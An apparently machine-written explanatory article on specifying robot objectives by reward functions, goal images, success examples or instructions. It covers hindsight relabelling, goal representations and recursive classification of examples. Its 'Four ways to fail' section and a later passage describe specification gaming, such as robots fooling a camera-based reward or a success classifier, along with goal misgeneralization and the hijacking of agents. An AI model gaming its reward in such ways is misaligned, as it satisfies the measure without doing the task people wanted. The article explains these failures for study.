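# Specifying AI objectives by example outcomes, by instructions in words, or by reward functions

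## What are the three ways of telling an AI system what to achieve?

A specification is what a person gives an AI system to convey what would count as doing a task. It usually takes one of three forms: examples of the finished result, an instruction in words, or a reward function, which is a formula or program that gives a number to each step of the system's behaviour. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that score how far a robot has got with a task, similarly sorts the goals in that literature into language, visual references, and programs. Most of the models took their goals in language.

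Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, points out that people can easily convey a task to each other by talking, showing a picture of the result or sending a how-to video, whereas setting a robot the same task takes substantial effort. The difficulty is partly that users may have nothing ready to write down. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that they have only an implicit understanding of what they want.

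### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the technical terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. For a robot arm at a table, the state might be a camera image and the action a small movement of the gripper. The agent learns by changing its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

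The agent does not simply go for the largest reward at the next step. It tries to maximize the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as the next one.

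For example, suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance in centimetres between a mug and a coaster, the mug starts 30 centimetres away, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A policy that moves the mug 10 centimetres per step receives rewards of −20, then −10, then zeros, for a return of −20 + 0.9 × (−10) = −29. A policy that never touches the mug receives −30 at every step forever, for a return of −30 / (1 − 0.9) = −300. Training therefore favours policies that move the mug to the coaster quickly, without anyone having to tell the agent how to push it.

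Sutton and Barto think designers should use rewards to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces and lose the game. The minus-distance reward falls slightly short of that standard, since it gives credit for getting closer as well as for arriving.

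### One task in four forms

The mug and coaster example comes from *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019). A robot arm had to push a mug across a table onto a coaster, using only colour images 84 pixels square. The mug's starting position varied between trials, and a trial succeeded only if the mug ended up completely within the coaster. A person could specify this task in at least four ways.

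The reward function can be a short formula, r = −d, where d is the distance from the mug to the coaster. The hard part is measuring d. A camera image doesn't contain this number, so somebody has to build a vision system that finds both objects, or fit the scene with sensors, and then do it again for the next task. Singh and colleagues report that earlier teams used thermal cameras to track liquids, motion-capture sensors to track objects, and accelerometers to detect the state of a door. The problem largely disappears in a simulator, because the program that draws the mug already has its coordinates. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge program-like goals most effective in simulation or in settings fitted with sensors.

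A photograph of the finished scene avoids the programming. The person puts the mug on the coaster, takes a picture, moves the mug away and gives the robot the picture as a goal state to reach. Training one policy to accept goal states as inputs and reach them is called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Somebody still has to arrange the scene beforehand, and the picture records everything in view, including the angle of the handle and the light from the window.

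The person can also supply many photographs of finished scenes that vary in things that don't matter: mug slightly off centre, handle turned away, different light. Singh and colleagues used 80 photographs for the mug. During about 90 minutes of practice, their robot also showed a person 25 of its own images and asked whether each counted as success. Each of the 80 photographs is a success example, which shows a state in which the task is done but not the actions that led there. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) defines example-based control as the problem of finding the policy most likely to solve the task, given success examples and no reward function. The examples act as an implicit reward. With only one example, as with the single photograph, the problem becomes goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

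Finally, the person can say "put the mug on the coaster". This doesn't require sensors or tidying the table. A policy that takes such an instruction as input is language-conditioned, and the leading kind in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Most of the effort falls on whoever trained the policy to connect the word "mug" with a particular shape on a table. People are also less explicit than a robot may need. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, imagine a household robot that can follow "Pick up the white mug and place it in the bin" but freezes when its owner asks it to clear the table. In their study, people compressed their instructions further as tasks grew.

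### Outcomes, demonstrations and preferences

A demonstration differs from a photograph of a finished scene because it records the whole performance, including every state and action. The learner either copies the demonstration or infers a reward from it. To demonstrate the mug task, a person would typically have to guide the robot's arm by hand or steer it remotely, which Singh and colleagues call burdensome and usually unintuitive. They also object that showing a robot how to do a task defeats a central goal of reinforcement learning, which is to let the robot discover a way by itself.

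A success example shows the result of a task, not how to achieve it. Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as an answer to the question "What would the world look like if the task were solved?" The person who collects the examples therefore doesn't have to be able to do the task the way the robot would, or at all. For example, they can use both hands to set up scenes for a robot with one arm, or search the internet for pictures of the completed task.

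With preference comparisons, a person picks the better of two attempts, and a model learns a reward from many such choices. Singh and colleagues considered this labour-intensive. An earlier study in simulation had put about a thousand queries to people, while their own robot needed 25 to 75 on each task. That comparison somewhat favours their method, since it leaves out the 80 photographs and the tasks were different. Their stronger objection is that early in training every attempt may be equally bad, which gives the person little basis for choosing.

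Specifying objectives by outcomes or preferences assumes, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. This is plainly true for the mug, since a child can see whether it is on the coaster without knowing how the arm's joints should move. Leike and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the bare answer may be no easier than finding it.

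### One specification, many objectives

All these forms fit a policy π(a|s, Z), which gives the probability of an action a given the state s and the specification Z. Z has to be interpreted at some point before the action. The policy can receive a photograph or a sentence as an input each time it acts. A reward function is usually applied earlier, during training, and shapes a policy that may never receive the formula itself. The 80 photographs were also used during training, to train a model that supplied the reward.

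*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) makes the scheme precise for tasks in which a robot must bring a physical environment into a given state. The person has in mind a set S* of acceptable goal states. For the mug, this set is large because the mug may sit anywhere within the coaster with its handle at any angle. A specification function turns the starting state and S* into what the robot receives, which could be coordinates, an image, a sentence or a list of conditions such as on(mug, coaster). The robot typically has no access to S* itself.

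That step loses information. One person might want the mug on the coaster, while another wants it on the coaster with the handle towards the chair. They would accept different sets of final positions, yet both could take the same photograph. The problem is that the robot cannot tell from the photograph alone which objective is meant, not that each person would accept more than one final position.

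A reward function can also leave the intended goal unclear, though less obviously. Anyone can compute −d, where d is the distance between the mug and the coaster, but the person who wrote it might want the mug to stand upright on the coaster or might only want the two to be close together.

### Four ways to fail

A specification is ambiguous when it fits several different objectives and nothing in it shows which one the person meant. The photograph with the handle towards the chair is an example.

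Misgeneralization appears after training, when an agent that behaved as intended in training competently pursues a different goal in a new situation. Suppose the coaster was always at the right-hand edge of the table while the robot practised. The robot may have learned to push mugs to the right-hand edge. If so, when somebody moves the coaster to the left, the robot will smoothly push the mug in the wrong direction. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for agents that still have the abilities the intended task requires. A robot that freezes under unfamiliar lighting has lost those abilities, which is a different fault and can be a milder one, since a robot that does nothing at least doesn't work towards the wrong goal.

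Gaming means satisfying the specification without doing the task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student copying a classmate's homework. If an overhead camera measured the distance d in the mug task, a robot with a gripper could hold the mug in the air above the coaster, where the camera would register no distance between them, and collect the maximum reward for as long as it held it there. Singh describes a real case on a very similar task, in which a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a success classifier, a model that estimates whether an image shows success. The arm moved in a peculiar way, and the classifier put the probability of success at 1.0 even though the robot had not done the task.

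In outside manipulation, a third party alters the specification, or the agent's reading of it, so that the agent pursues another objective. For example, a prankster might slip photographs of a mug at the table's edge into the set of 80. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, warns that fraudsters can "hijack" agents that often have broad access to people's private files and email. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines tampering as secret interference with a system's development, which would cover the prankster. It defines jailbreaking as using prompts to get past a system's safeguards, and the person doing that may well be the user rather than a third party.

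The four overlap in practice, but none reduces to another. The overhead-camera reward is unambiguous, since everyone who computes it for a given state gets the same number. The robot can still game it by getting a high number without putting the mug on a coaster. Gaming exploits a flaw that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification, in which the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for the intended one.

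Misgeneralization can occur even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) discusses an agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. The agent instead learned to go to the end of the level, which in training had nearly always coincided with getting the coin.

The coin case is arguably just ambiguity, because the training levels fitted both objectives about equally well, but that explanation does not cover every case. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world where apples earned reward and shields never did, although shields protected it from monsters. Training included the information that distinguished the intended goal from a general preference for shields. Even so, an agent that had practised only on short episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense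 of apples after the monsters were gone.

Outside manipulation can cause a failure even when the specification is clear and correct and the system has learned it properly, for example if a stranger replaces the instruction. The failures can also occur together, as Bengio and colleagues note of misspecification and misgeneralization, so we can't tell which of them occurred just from seeing a mug in the wrong place.

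## How does an agent learn to reach a goal state it is shown?

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a policy π(a|s, g) that receives the goal g along with the state s, so a person can change a robot's task by swapping the picture it is shown. A robot trained to match only one photograph of the mug on its coaster would have to be trained again for the next photograph.

### One policy for many goals

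Training runs in episodes, each with a time limit. At the start of an episode, the training program picks a goal and holds it fixed. At every step, the policy chooses an action from the current state and the goal, and the program checks whether the new state is close enough to the goal:

$$r(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \lVert m(s)-g\rVert\le\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here m(s) is the part of the state that the goal is about, and ε is the tolerance. For the mug, m(s) could be its position on the table and ε could be one centimetre. Some researchers, including Yang and Pajarinen in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), use a reward of −1 at every step short of the goal and 0 on arrival. With either reward, the agent does best by arriving early.

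*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change over time. The algorithm kept a table of values, and each step the agent took updated the values for every goal. It carried knowledge over from one goal to another. In a moderately large artificial world, it beat Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state.

A table doesn't work when the goals are camera images, because there are too many possible images to list. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a single function V(s, g), which estimates the long-term reward from state s when the goal is g. They turned the state and the goal into separate lists of numbers and learned to combine the two. They showed that this function can generalize to goals that were not used in training, as a robot must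 when its goal is a new photograph.

### Storing a failure as a success

An untrained agent almost never earns this reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits that the agent must turn into a target pattern, flipping one bit per step. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so the agent will practically never hit the target by chance, and without a success it has nothing to learn from. The paper's remedy is to afterwards treat the state the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

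Suppose a corridor has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. The agent starts in cell 0 and has seven moves to reach cell 7. On each move, it can step left, step right or stay put. It steps right four times, then stays in cell 4 for the remaining three moves. With cell 7 as the goal, every move earns a reward of 0, just as if the agent had never left cell 0.

Hindsight relabelling stores the episode twice, once with the original goal, cell 7, and once with cell 4 as the goal and the rewards recalculated to match. The last column below gives the value of the cell where each move begins, after the agent has replayed the second copy enough times. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the goal cell has a value of 1.

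| Move | Reward if the goal is cell 7 | Reward if the goal is cell 4 | Learned value for goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

The values spread backwards from the goal. Cell 3 is one step from a cell worth 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 1. Cell 2 is one step from cell 3, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9, and so on. In the copy with cell 7 as the goal, every move leads to a cell worth 0, so the estimates stay at 0 however often the agent replays that copy.

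The second copy is an accurate record because the goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. A step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 whatever the agent's goal was. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions a different policy chose. The program must also be able to find a goal that any given state satisfies, which is trivial when the goal is a corridor cell or a mug's position.

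A failed attempt can provide many examples of success. After cell 0 the agent visited four other cells, after cell 1 three, after cell 2 two and after cell 3 one, so its four moves contain ten examples of reaching a cell. Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled extra goals from later states like these, and found that four or eight per stored step worked best.

The agent still has to learn about cell 7. Suppose a later episode starts in cell 4 and reaches cell 7, which gives cell 4 a value of 0.9³ = 0.73 for that goal. When the agent next replays the first copy of the old episode, cell 3 gets a value of 0.66 because it leads to cell 4. Eventually cell 0 gets a value of 0.48 for cell 7, even though no episode ran from cell 0 to cell 7.

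Yang and Pajarinen call joining episodes this way goal stitching. It works best when the program also pairs old steps with goals from unrelated episodes, but the agent could not have reached many of those goals from where it was. So they trained a classifier to estimate which goals the agent could reach, and sampled those more often. This improved results on six simulated manipulation tasks, in one case by nearly 50% over the baseline.

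In the original experiments, a standard algorithm solved the bit-flipping task with up to 13 bits, or about 8,000 patterns. With relabelling, it easily handled 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ patterns. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a chosen spot, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Their standard algorithm for continuous movements solved none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all of them with it. They then moved the lifting policy to a real robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in the positions, it succeeded in all five.

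They also tried rewarding the arm for getting the object closer to the target, much like the minus-distance reward for the mug. Both versions of the algorithm failed on all three tasks. One explanation they offer is that such a reward penalizes a clumsy early push in the wrong direction, and some of their agents did learn not to touch the box at all. They tried only simple formulas, so the result doesn't rule out distance rewards in general, but it does show that a reward with more information in it can be harder to learn from.

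### Two meanings of the learned value

In the corridor, the value of a cell is γ raised to the number of steps to the goal. One can therefore turn any value back into a number of steps by taking a logarithm:

$$d^*(s,g)=\log_\gamma V^*(s,g)$$

The star marks the value under the best possible policy. A value of 0.656 with γ = 0.9 gives a distance of four steps. This is called the temporal distance, and it equals the length of the shortest path when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, it combines the time needed with the risk of failure. If a push puts the mug on the coaster half the time and otherwise knocks it to the floor, where the robot can't retrieve it, the value is 0.45 and the distance is about 7.6 steps, even though the robot either finishes in one step or never does.

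The value can also stand for a probability. Imagine stopping the clock at a random future moment, with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. The probability of finding the agent at the goal at that moment is

$$P(g\mid s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=g)$$

which is the discounted sum of the 0-or-1 rewards, scaled by 1 − γ. As Yang and Pajarinen point out, the distance reading assumes that the episode ends on arrival, while the probability reading does not.

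Whether an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal affects what the agent learns to do. Suppose one policy gets a mug to a coaster in four steps but then pushes it straight off the other side, while another takes six steps and leaves it there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for arriving, the first policy is better if episodes end on arrival, scoring 0.9⁴ = 0.66 against 0.9⁶ = 0.53. If episodes continue and each step with the mug in place earns 0.1, the first policy earns that reward only once and scores 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.07, while the second scores 0.53. Most people who ask for a mug on a coaster want it to stay there, so letting episodes continue is closer to what they mean.

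### Learning from the order of events

The probability reading makes it possible to drop the reward function. C-learning, which Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine introduced in 2020, estimates the probability by training a classifier on pairs of moments. The program takes a state and action from the agent's records and adds a second state. Half the time this is a state that really came later in the same episode, and half the time it is a random state from the whole collection. The classifier has to tell which is which, and if it does so as well as possible, its output C satisfies

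$$\frac{C}{1-C}=\frac{p(g\text{ comes later}\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

If the mug is on the coaster in 3% of all recorded states but in 12% of those that follow a certain push, the ratio is 4 and the classifier should output 0.8. The agent chooses an action by comparing this ratio across the available actions. The goal's overall frequency, p(g), is the same for all of them, so the action with the highest ratio is the most likely to lead to the goal. The labels come entirely from the order of events, so nobody has to score anything as a success. The method is recursive because the classifier's own predictions at the next step help set its training targets. This lets it make predictions about a new policy using records that an older one produced.

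Contrastive reinforcement learning, from 2022, compares each state that actually followed with many random ones at once. It turns the state and action into one list of numbers and the goal into another, and trains them so that their product is high when the goal did follow. However, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) note in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that the method assumes each state corresponds to one goal, so it has no natural way to handle "fold the laundry", which many different states would satisfy.

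### What counts as close

Every version of the method needs a definition of "near the goal", such as a distance tolerance, and somebody has to choose it. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push as successful if the 5-centimetre-wide box ended within 7 centimetres of the target. A mug with a base 8 centimetres across sits completely inside a coaster 10 centimetres across only if their centres are within 1 centimetre of each other. A policy with a perfect score at a tolerance of 7 centimetres could leave the mug half off the coaster every time.

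Comparing photographs pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure how close the robot is to its goal. The mug-pushing robot used images 84 pixels square, which is 7,056 pixels, and the mug might cover 100 of them. If the mug is in the wrong place, the image differs from the goal in about 200 pixels, 100 where the mug is and 100 where it should be. The other 97% match, so by this measure the task is nearly finished before the robot has done anything.

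The score is also a poor guide to progress. Suppose the mug differs from the table by 0.5 in brightness, so that the squared differences over 200 pixels add up to 200 × 0.25 = 50. The total stays at 50 whether the mug is 20 or 60 centimetres away, and starts to fall only when the mug's outline overlaps the one in the photograph. If the mug is exactly in place but the light makes all 7,056 pixels 0.1 brighter, the total is 7,056 × 0.01 ≈ 71, so it counts as further from the goal than the misplaced mug.

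A distance measured in steps avoids much of this, and an agent can learn one from its own experience. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in a simpler relative of hindsight relabelling, in which the agent just imitates its relabelled episodes. If the agent aims for point B and ends up at point C, it learns a route to C but ignores the evidence that this was a bad way to reach B. To use that evidence, it must judge how far C is from B. Fixed distances are unreliable for this. For example, the geometric distance between readings from a laser range sensor is a poor measure of progress. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate whether two states lie close together in time in the agent's own episodes, and used its estimates to correct the policy.

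Temporal distance measures how much work remains, but the person who set the goal still has to decide how much is acceptable. If a mug overhangs its coaster by a centimetre, the temporal distance is very small because one nudge would finish the job, yet the person would say the job isn't done.

### Describing a goal by its distances

If temporal distance is a good measure of closeness, it may also be a good way to describe the goal to the policy. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) replace the goal state with a list of its temporal distances from every state. In the corridor, cell 7 becomes (7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2), since it is seven steps from cell 0, six from cell 1 and so on. They prove that the full list contains enough information for an optimal policy. They also prove that two images of the same underlying situation get the same list, provided each image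 could have come from only one situation. For example, a change in the light doesn't change the distances.

Turning the mug takes the robot extra steps, so the distances do depend on the angle of the handle, even if the person doesn't care about it. The description filters out whatever doesn't affect reaching the goal, whether or not it matters to the person.

Nobody can list the distances from every possible camera image, so a network learns two short codes, one for the state and one for the goal, whose product approximates the value. The policy then receives the goal's code instead of the goal. Park and colleagues tested this on OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and can't practise. On 13 tasks where the agent received exact positions rather than images, average success was 41% with the goal's code, compared with 34%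 with the raw goal and 35% with the best of the four rival codes. Success rose from 35% to 60% on a task with two cubes, but fell from 47% to 31% on one in which a four-legged robot dribbles a ball.

With images, the new code matched or beat all the alternatives on five of seven tasks, but it scored zero on two button puzzles where the raw image had scored 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues traced the failure to where the network combines its inputs. A policy with raw images can stack the current and goal images and compare them pixel by pixel, but it can't do this once a network has compressed the goal separately. When the researchers made the raw-image policy process the two images separately, it scored zero too.

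In *DAGR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by making the goal's code depend on the current state, so that it could mark what still needed doing. With exact positions, success improved on every navigation task but one. On manipulation tasks and puzzles, the method matched the original code or did worse.

### Does a better description help?

In September 2026, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* They used simulated mazes, where a program can compute the exact shortest path between any two places. They could therefore give the agent a perfect version of the code that Park and colleagues had approximated, without changing the rest of the learning system. The perfect code made no statistically detectable difference in six of nine comparisons, improved results in two and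 worsened them in one.

They then degraded the perfect code in steps, until distant goals were in reverse order of distance, and the success rate barely changed. Finally, they replaced it with random numbers that identified the goal's cell but carried no information about distance. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, the success rate was 30% with the perfect code, 32% with the learned code and 32% with the random code. With five to eight training runs per setting, the test could have missed differences of several percentage points, but probably not a large advantage.

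How the agent received its own position did matter. Adding the same kind of random code for the robot's current cell, instead of the goal's, raised success by about 40 percentage points. Adding sines and cosines of the robot's coordinates to its input, a simpler method that needs no map, raised success from 32% to 84%.

Goal codes did help in the same maze, where the raw goal gave only 16%, about half of what any of the codes achieved. But since random numbers did as well as exact distances, the gain probably comes from making goals easier to tell apart. Sakib and colleagues tested only navigation with exact positions, and found that their fix for the robot's position did not carry over to manipulation. The two-cube result, which is more relevant to the mug, therefore remains unexplained.

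### Goals as conditions

All these codes start from one particular goal state. Matthews and colleagues instead defined goals as conditions that many states can satisfy, such as holding five pieces of wood, owning a stone pickaxe or standing with a furnace to the right. They used Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, so the agent never sees the same view twice and a picture of a target state would be meaningless. A single state can satisfy several conditions at once. The full game has 512 conditions, and a simpler version has 136.

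Matthews and colleagues had a finite list of goals, so they could return to Kaelbling's approach and learn about all of them from every step. Their network takes in only the state and outputs values for all 512 goals at once. Training was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, whereas relabelling each step 512 times would have been 264 times slower than their method. The network did worse on easy goals, apparently because it has to cover the whole list without any input indicating which goal matters. They therefore used it to help a second, ordinary network that does receive the goal as an input.

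After a billion steps in the full game, one version of this pair collected a piece of wood in essentially every attempt, made a stone pickaxe in 87% and got a piece of coal in 57%. It never made an iron pickaxe. The wording of the conditions also affected the results. The agent held two arrows in 81% of attempts but one arrow in only 1%, probably because arrows come in pairs in the game and the condition requires an exact count.

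For the mug, the corresponding goal would be the condition on(mug, coaster), which leaves out the handle and the light. In Craftax, a program can check every condition directly from what the agent observes, but on a real table somebody would have to build the same vision system that made the reward function hard to write. A person who can't build it can still take several photographs of mugs on coasters and leave the agent to work out what the photographs have in common.

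## How can examples of success take the place of a reward function?

Example-based control turns examples of success and a record of a robot's actions into a policy. Suppose a person has taken 80 photographs of mugs on coasters, and the robot has recorded several hours of its own pushing. The photographs show the finished task but not how to do it. The recording shows what each push did, though nobody has marked which pushes were good.

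### The objective

Let e be 1 if the task is done at a given moment and 0 if it isn't, so that p(e = 1 | s) is the probability that state s counts as success. A mug in the middle of the coaster might score 1, and a mug that slightly overhangs it 0.3. In the problem that Eysenbach and colleagues define, the agent never sees these probabilities. It receives only the success examples and a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. It has to find the policy that maximizes the discounted probability of future success:

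$$P(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(e_{t+k}=1\mid s_{t+k})\big]$$

The objective is the probability that the agent is in a successful state at a random time. It differs from the objective for a goal state only in that any successful state counts, so the two problems are the same when there is a single success example.

### Recursive classification

If each recorded move were labeled with whether success followed, an ordinary classifier could learn to predict success. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021), a less technical account of the method, explains how a program can fill in these labels when they are missing. The program labels the success examples as successes. Any other move is about as likely to lead to success as the state it produces, so the program uses the classifier's existing estimate for that state. Because the classifier learns from its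 own estimates, the method is called recursive classification of examples, or RCE.

The derivation starts from the classifier one would train if the notes existed. It takes a state s and an action a, and outputs a number C(s, a) between 0 and 1. Its positive cases are pairs of states and actions that led to success, and its negative cases are random pairs from the record. The positive cases get a weight of p(e₊ = 1), the overall probability of future success, and the negative cases a weight of 1. The best possible output is then

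$$C(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a\mid e_+=1)\,p(e_+=1)}{p(s,a\mid e_+=1)\,p(e_+=1)+p(s,a)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the numerator equals P(s, a) × p(s, a). The factor p(s, a) therefore cancels, which leaves C = P / (1 + P), or

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=P(s,a)$$

With these weights, an output of 0.5 means certain success, and an even chance corresponds to an output of one third.

The program can't train this classifier directly, because it doesn't know which recorded pairs led to success. But future success is a mixture of two things: whether the task is done now, with weight 1 − γ, and whether it will be done from the next state onwards, with weight γ. The photographs supply evidence about the present, and the classifier's own ratio at the next state supplies an estimate of the future. Training therefore maximizes

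$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s^*}\big[\log C(s^*,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\big[\gamma w\log C(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log(1-C(s,a))\big]$$

where s* is a success example, s′ is the state that followed, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and w is the expected ratio C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)).

The term with s* raises the output at the success examples. The term with w raises it at recorded moves, and by more when the next state looks better. The term with log(1 − C) lowers it at every recorded move, good or bad. If a push doesn't lead towards success, only this last term affects its output, which falls towards 0. The photographs don't include actions, so the program fills in the action the current policy would take in each photographed state.

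If the classifier is as good as possible, its ratios satisfy

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right]$$

This has the form of a Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Here the examples provide the first term, which ordinarily comes from a reward function.

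The program alternates between improving the classifier, shifting the policy towards actions with higher outputs, and, if the robot can practise, collecting new attempts.

### A chain of three states

Suppose the mug starts in state A, far from the coaster. One push moves it to state B, beside the coaster, and a second moves it to state C, on the coaster, where it stays. Only state C counts as success, and the discount factor is 0.9. All the ratios start at 0, and each round of updates uses the ratios from the previous round. The ratios then change as follows.

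| Round | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In each round, state C gets 0.1 for being a success now, plus 0.9 times its own previous ratio, so its ratio approaches 1. State B gets nothing for the present and 0.9 times C's ratio, and state A gets 0.9 times B's ratio. The final ratios for A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which correspond to classifier outputs of about 0.45, 0.47 and 0.5.

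The result depends on success lasting. If the mug always slid off the coaster after one step and the robot couldn't retrieve it, the ratio would be only 0.1 in state C, 0.09 in state B and 0.081 in state A.

### The reward that remains

Nobody wrote a reward function for this chain, but the agent behaves as if somebody had. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, when a table can list all the states and actions, the expected updates of their method are the same as those of value iteration, a standard algorithm that applies the Bellman equation over and over, with the reward

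$$r(s)=(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1\mid s)$$

Value iteration converges in such problems, so recursive classification does too. If the classifier is ideal, always choosing the action with the highest classifier output also provably gives a policy at least as good as the previous one.

The agent thus still uses a reward, which it infers from data. Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contrastive Example-Based Control* that anyone who assembles a set of success examples is implicitly defining a reward function. They assume, as in recursive classification, that the reward for a state is proportional to its frequency among the examples divided by its frequency in the robot's record. Suppose that 60 of the 80 photographs happen to show the mug's handle on the right and 20 show it on the left, while the robot's record contains both equally often. The implied reward is then three times as high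 for a handle on the right, even if the person doesn't care which side it is on.

Conversely, any reward function that depends on the state and is never negative can be converted into an equivalent set of examples by sampling states in proportion to their reward. In principle, then, examples can express whatever such a reward function can.

The method divides by each state's frequency in the record as a substitute for how often the user was in that state when collecting the examples, which is unknown. Eysenbach and colleagues also leave the overall success rate out of their training objective, although it appears in their derivation. This multiplies every ratio by the same constant. If state C made up a third of the record, the ratios in the chain would be 2.43, 2.7 and 3 instead of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The ranking of actions stays the same, which is all the policy needs, but the ratios are no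 longer probabilities.

A person who gives examples of success doesn't have to write a reward formula, fit sensors to the table or decide how much each part of the task should count. Recursive classification also doesn't need the separate reward model that earlier methods trained on success examples, so it avoids that model's settings and potential bugs. But the agent still maximizes a score, which can still be wrong and is harder to inspect than a formula because it exists only inside the classifier.

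The implied reward is the ratio at one step minus γ times the ratio at the next. In the chain, this correctly gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for state A, 0 for state B and 0.1 for state C. If the classifier overestimated state B's ratio by 0.1, the implied reward for state B would also be 0.1, so a mug beside the coaster would earn as much reward as a mug on it. An agent can seek out such errors, as robots trained on explicit success classifiers have done.

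An agent given only a goal state and no reward function can still maximize an implicit reward. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a contrastive agent that always practises on the same goal. They proved, under an assumption about how well training aligns the agent's internal representations, that it maximizes a discounted sum of similarities between the representations of the states it visits and that of the goal. This implicit reward changes during training, even though the goal stays fixed. Early on, nearly every state's representation is similar to the goal's. States on failed attempts gradually lose that similarity, which sends the agent elsewhere. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to it.

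### The 2021 experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues tested recursive classification on seven simulated manipulation tasks. A robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, close a box and move an object into a bin. A simulated hand had to open a door and hammer a nail into a board. Each task came with 200 success examples, and they used hand-written rewards only to measure the results. Earlier work on the hammering task had rewarded the agent based on the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail, and whether the nail had gone in.

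Recursive classification did best on all seven tasks. Most of the other methods first learned a reward from the examples and then applied reinforcement learning to it. One method, SQIL, assigns a reward of 1 to the success examples and 0 to everything else. SQIL made progress on the two easiest tasks, but none of the other methods compared with recursive classification made any progress on hammering or bin picking, and neither did SQIL.

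The examples were easy to produce partly because the tasks were simulated. A program made the drawer examples by opening the drawer a random amount and placing the gripper on the handle. For another task, clearing an object off a table, the program deleted the object. The door and hammering examples came from the last 50 observations of human demonstrations, so people did have to perform those tasks, although the agent saw only the ends of their attempts.

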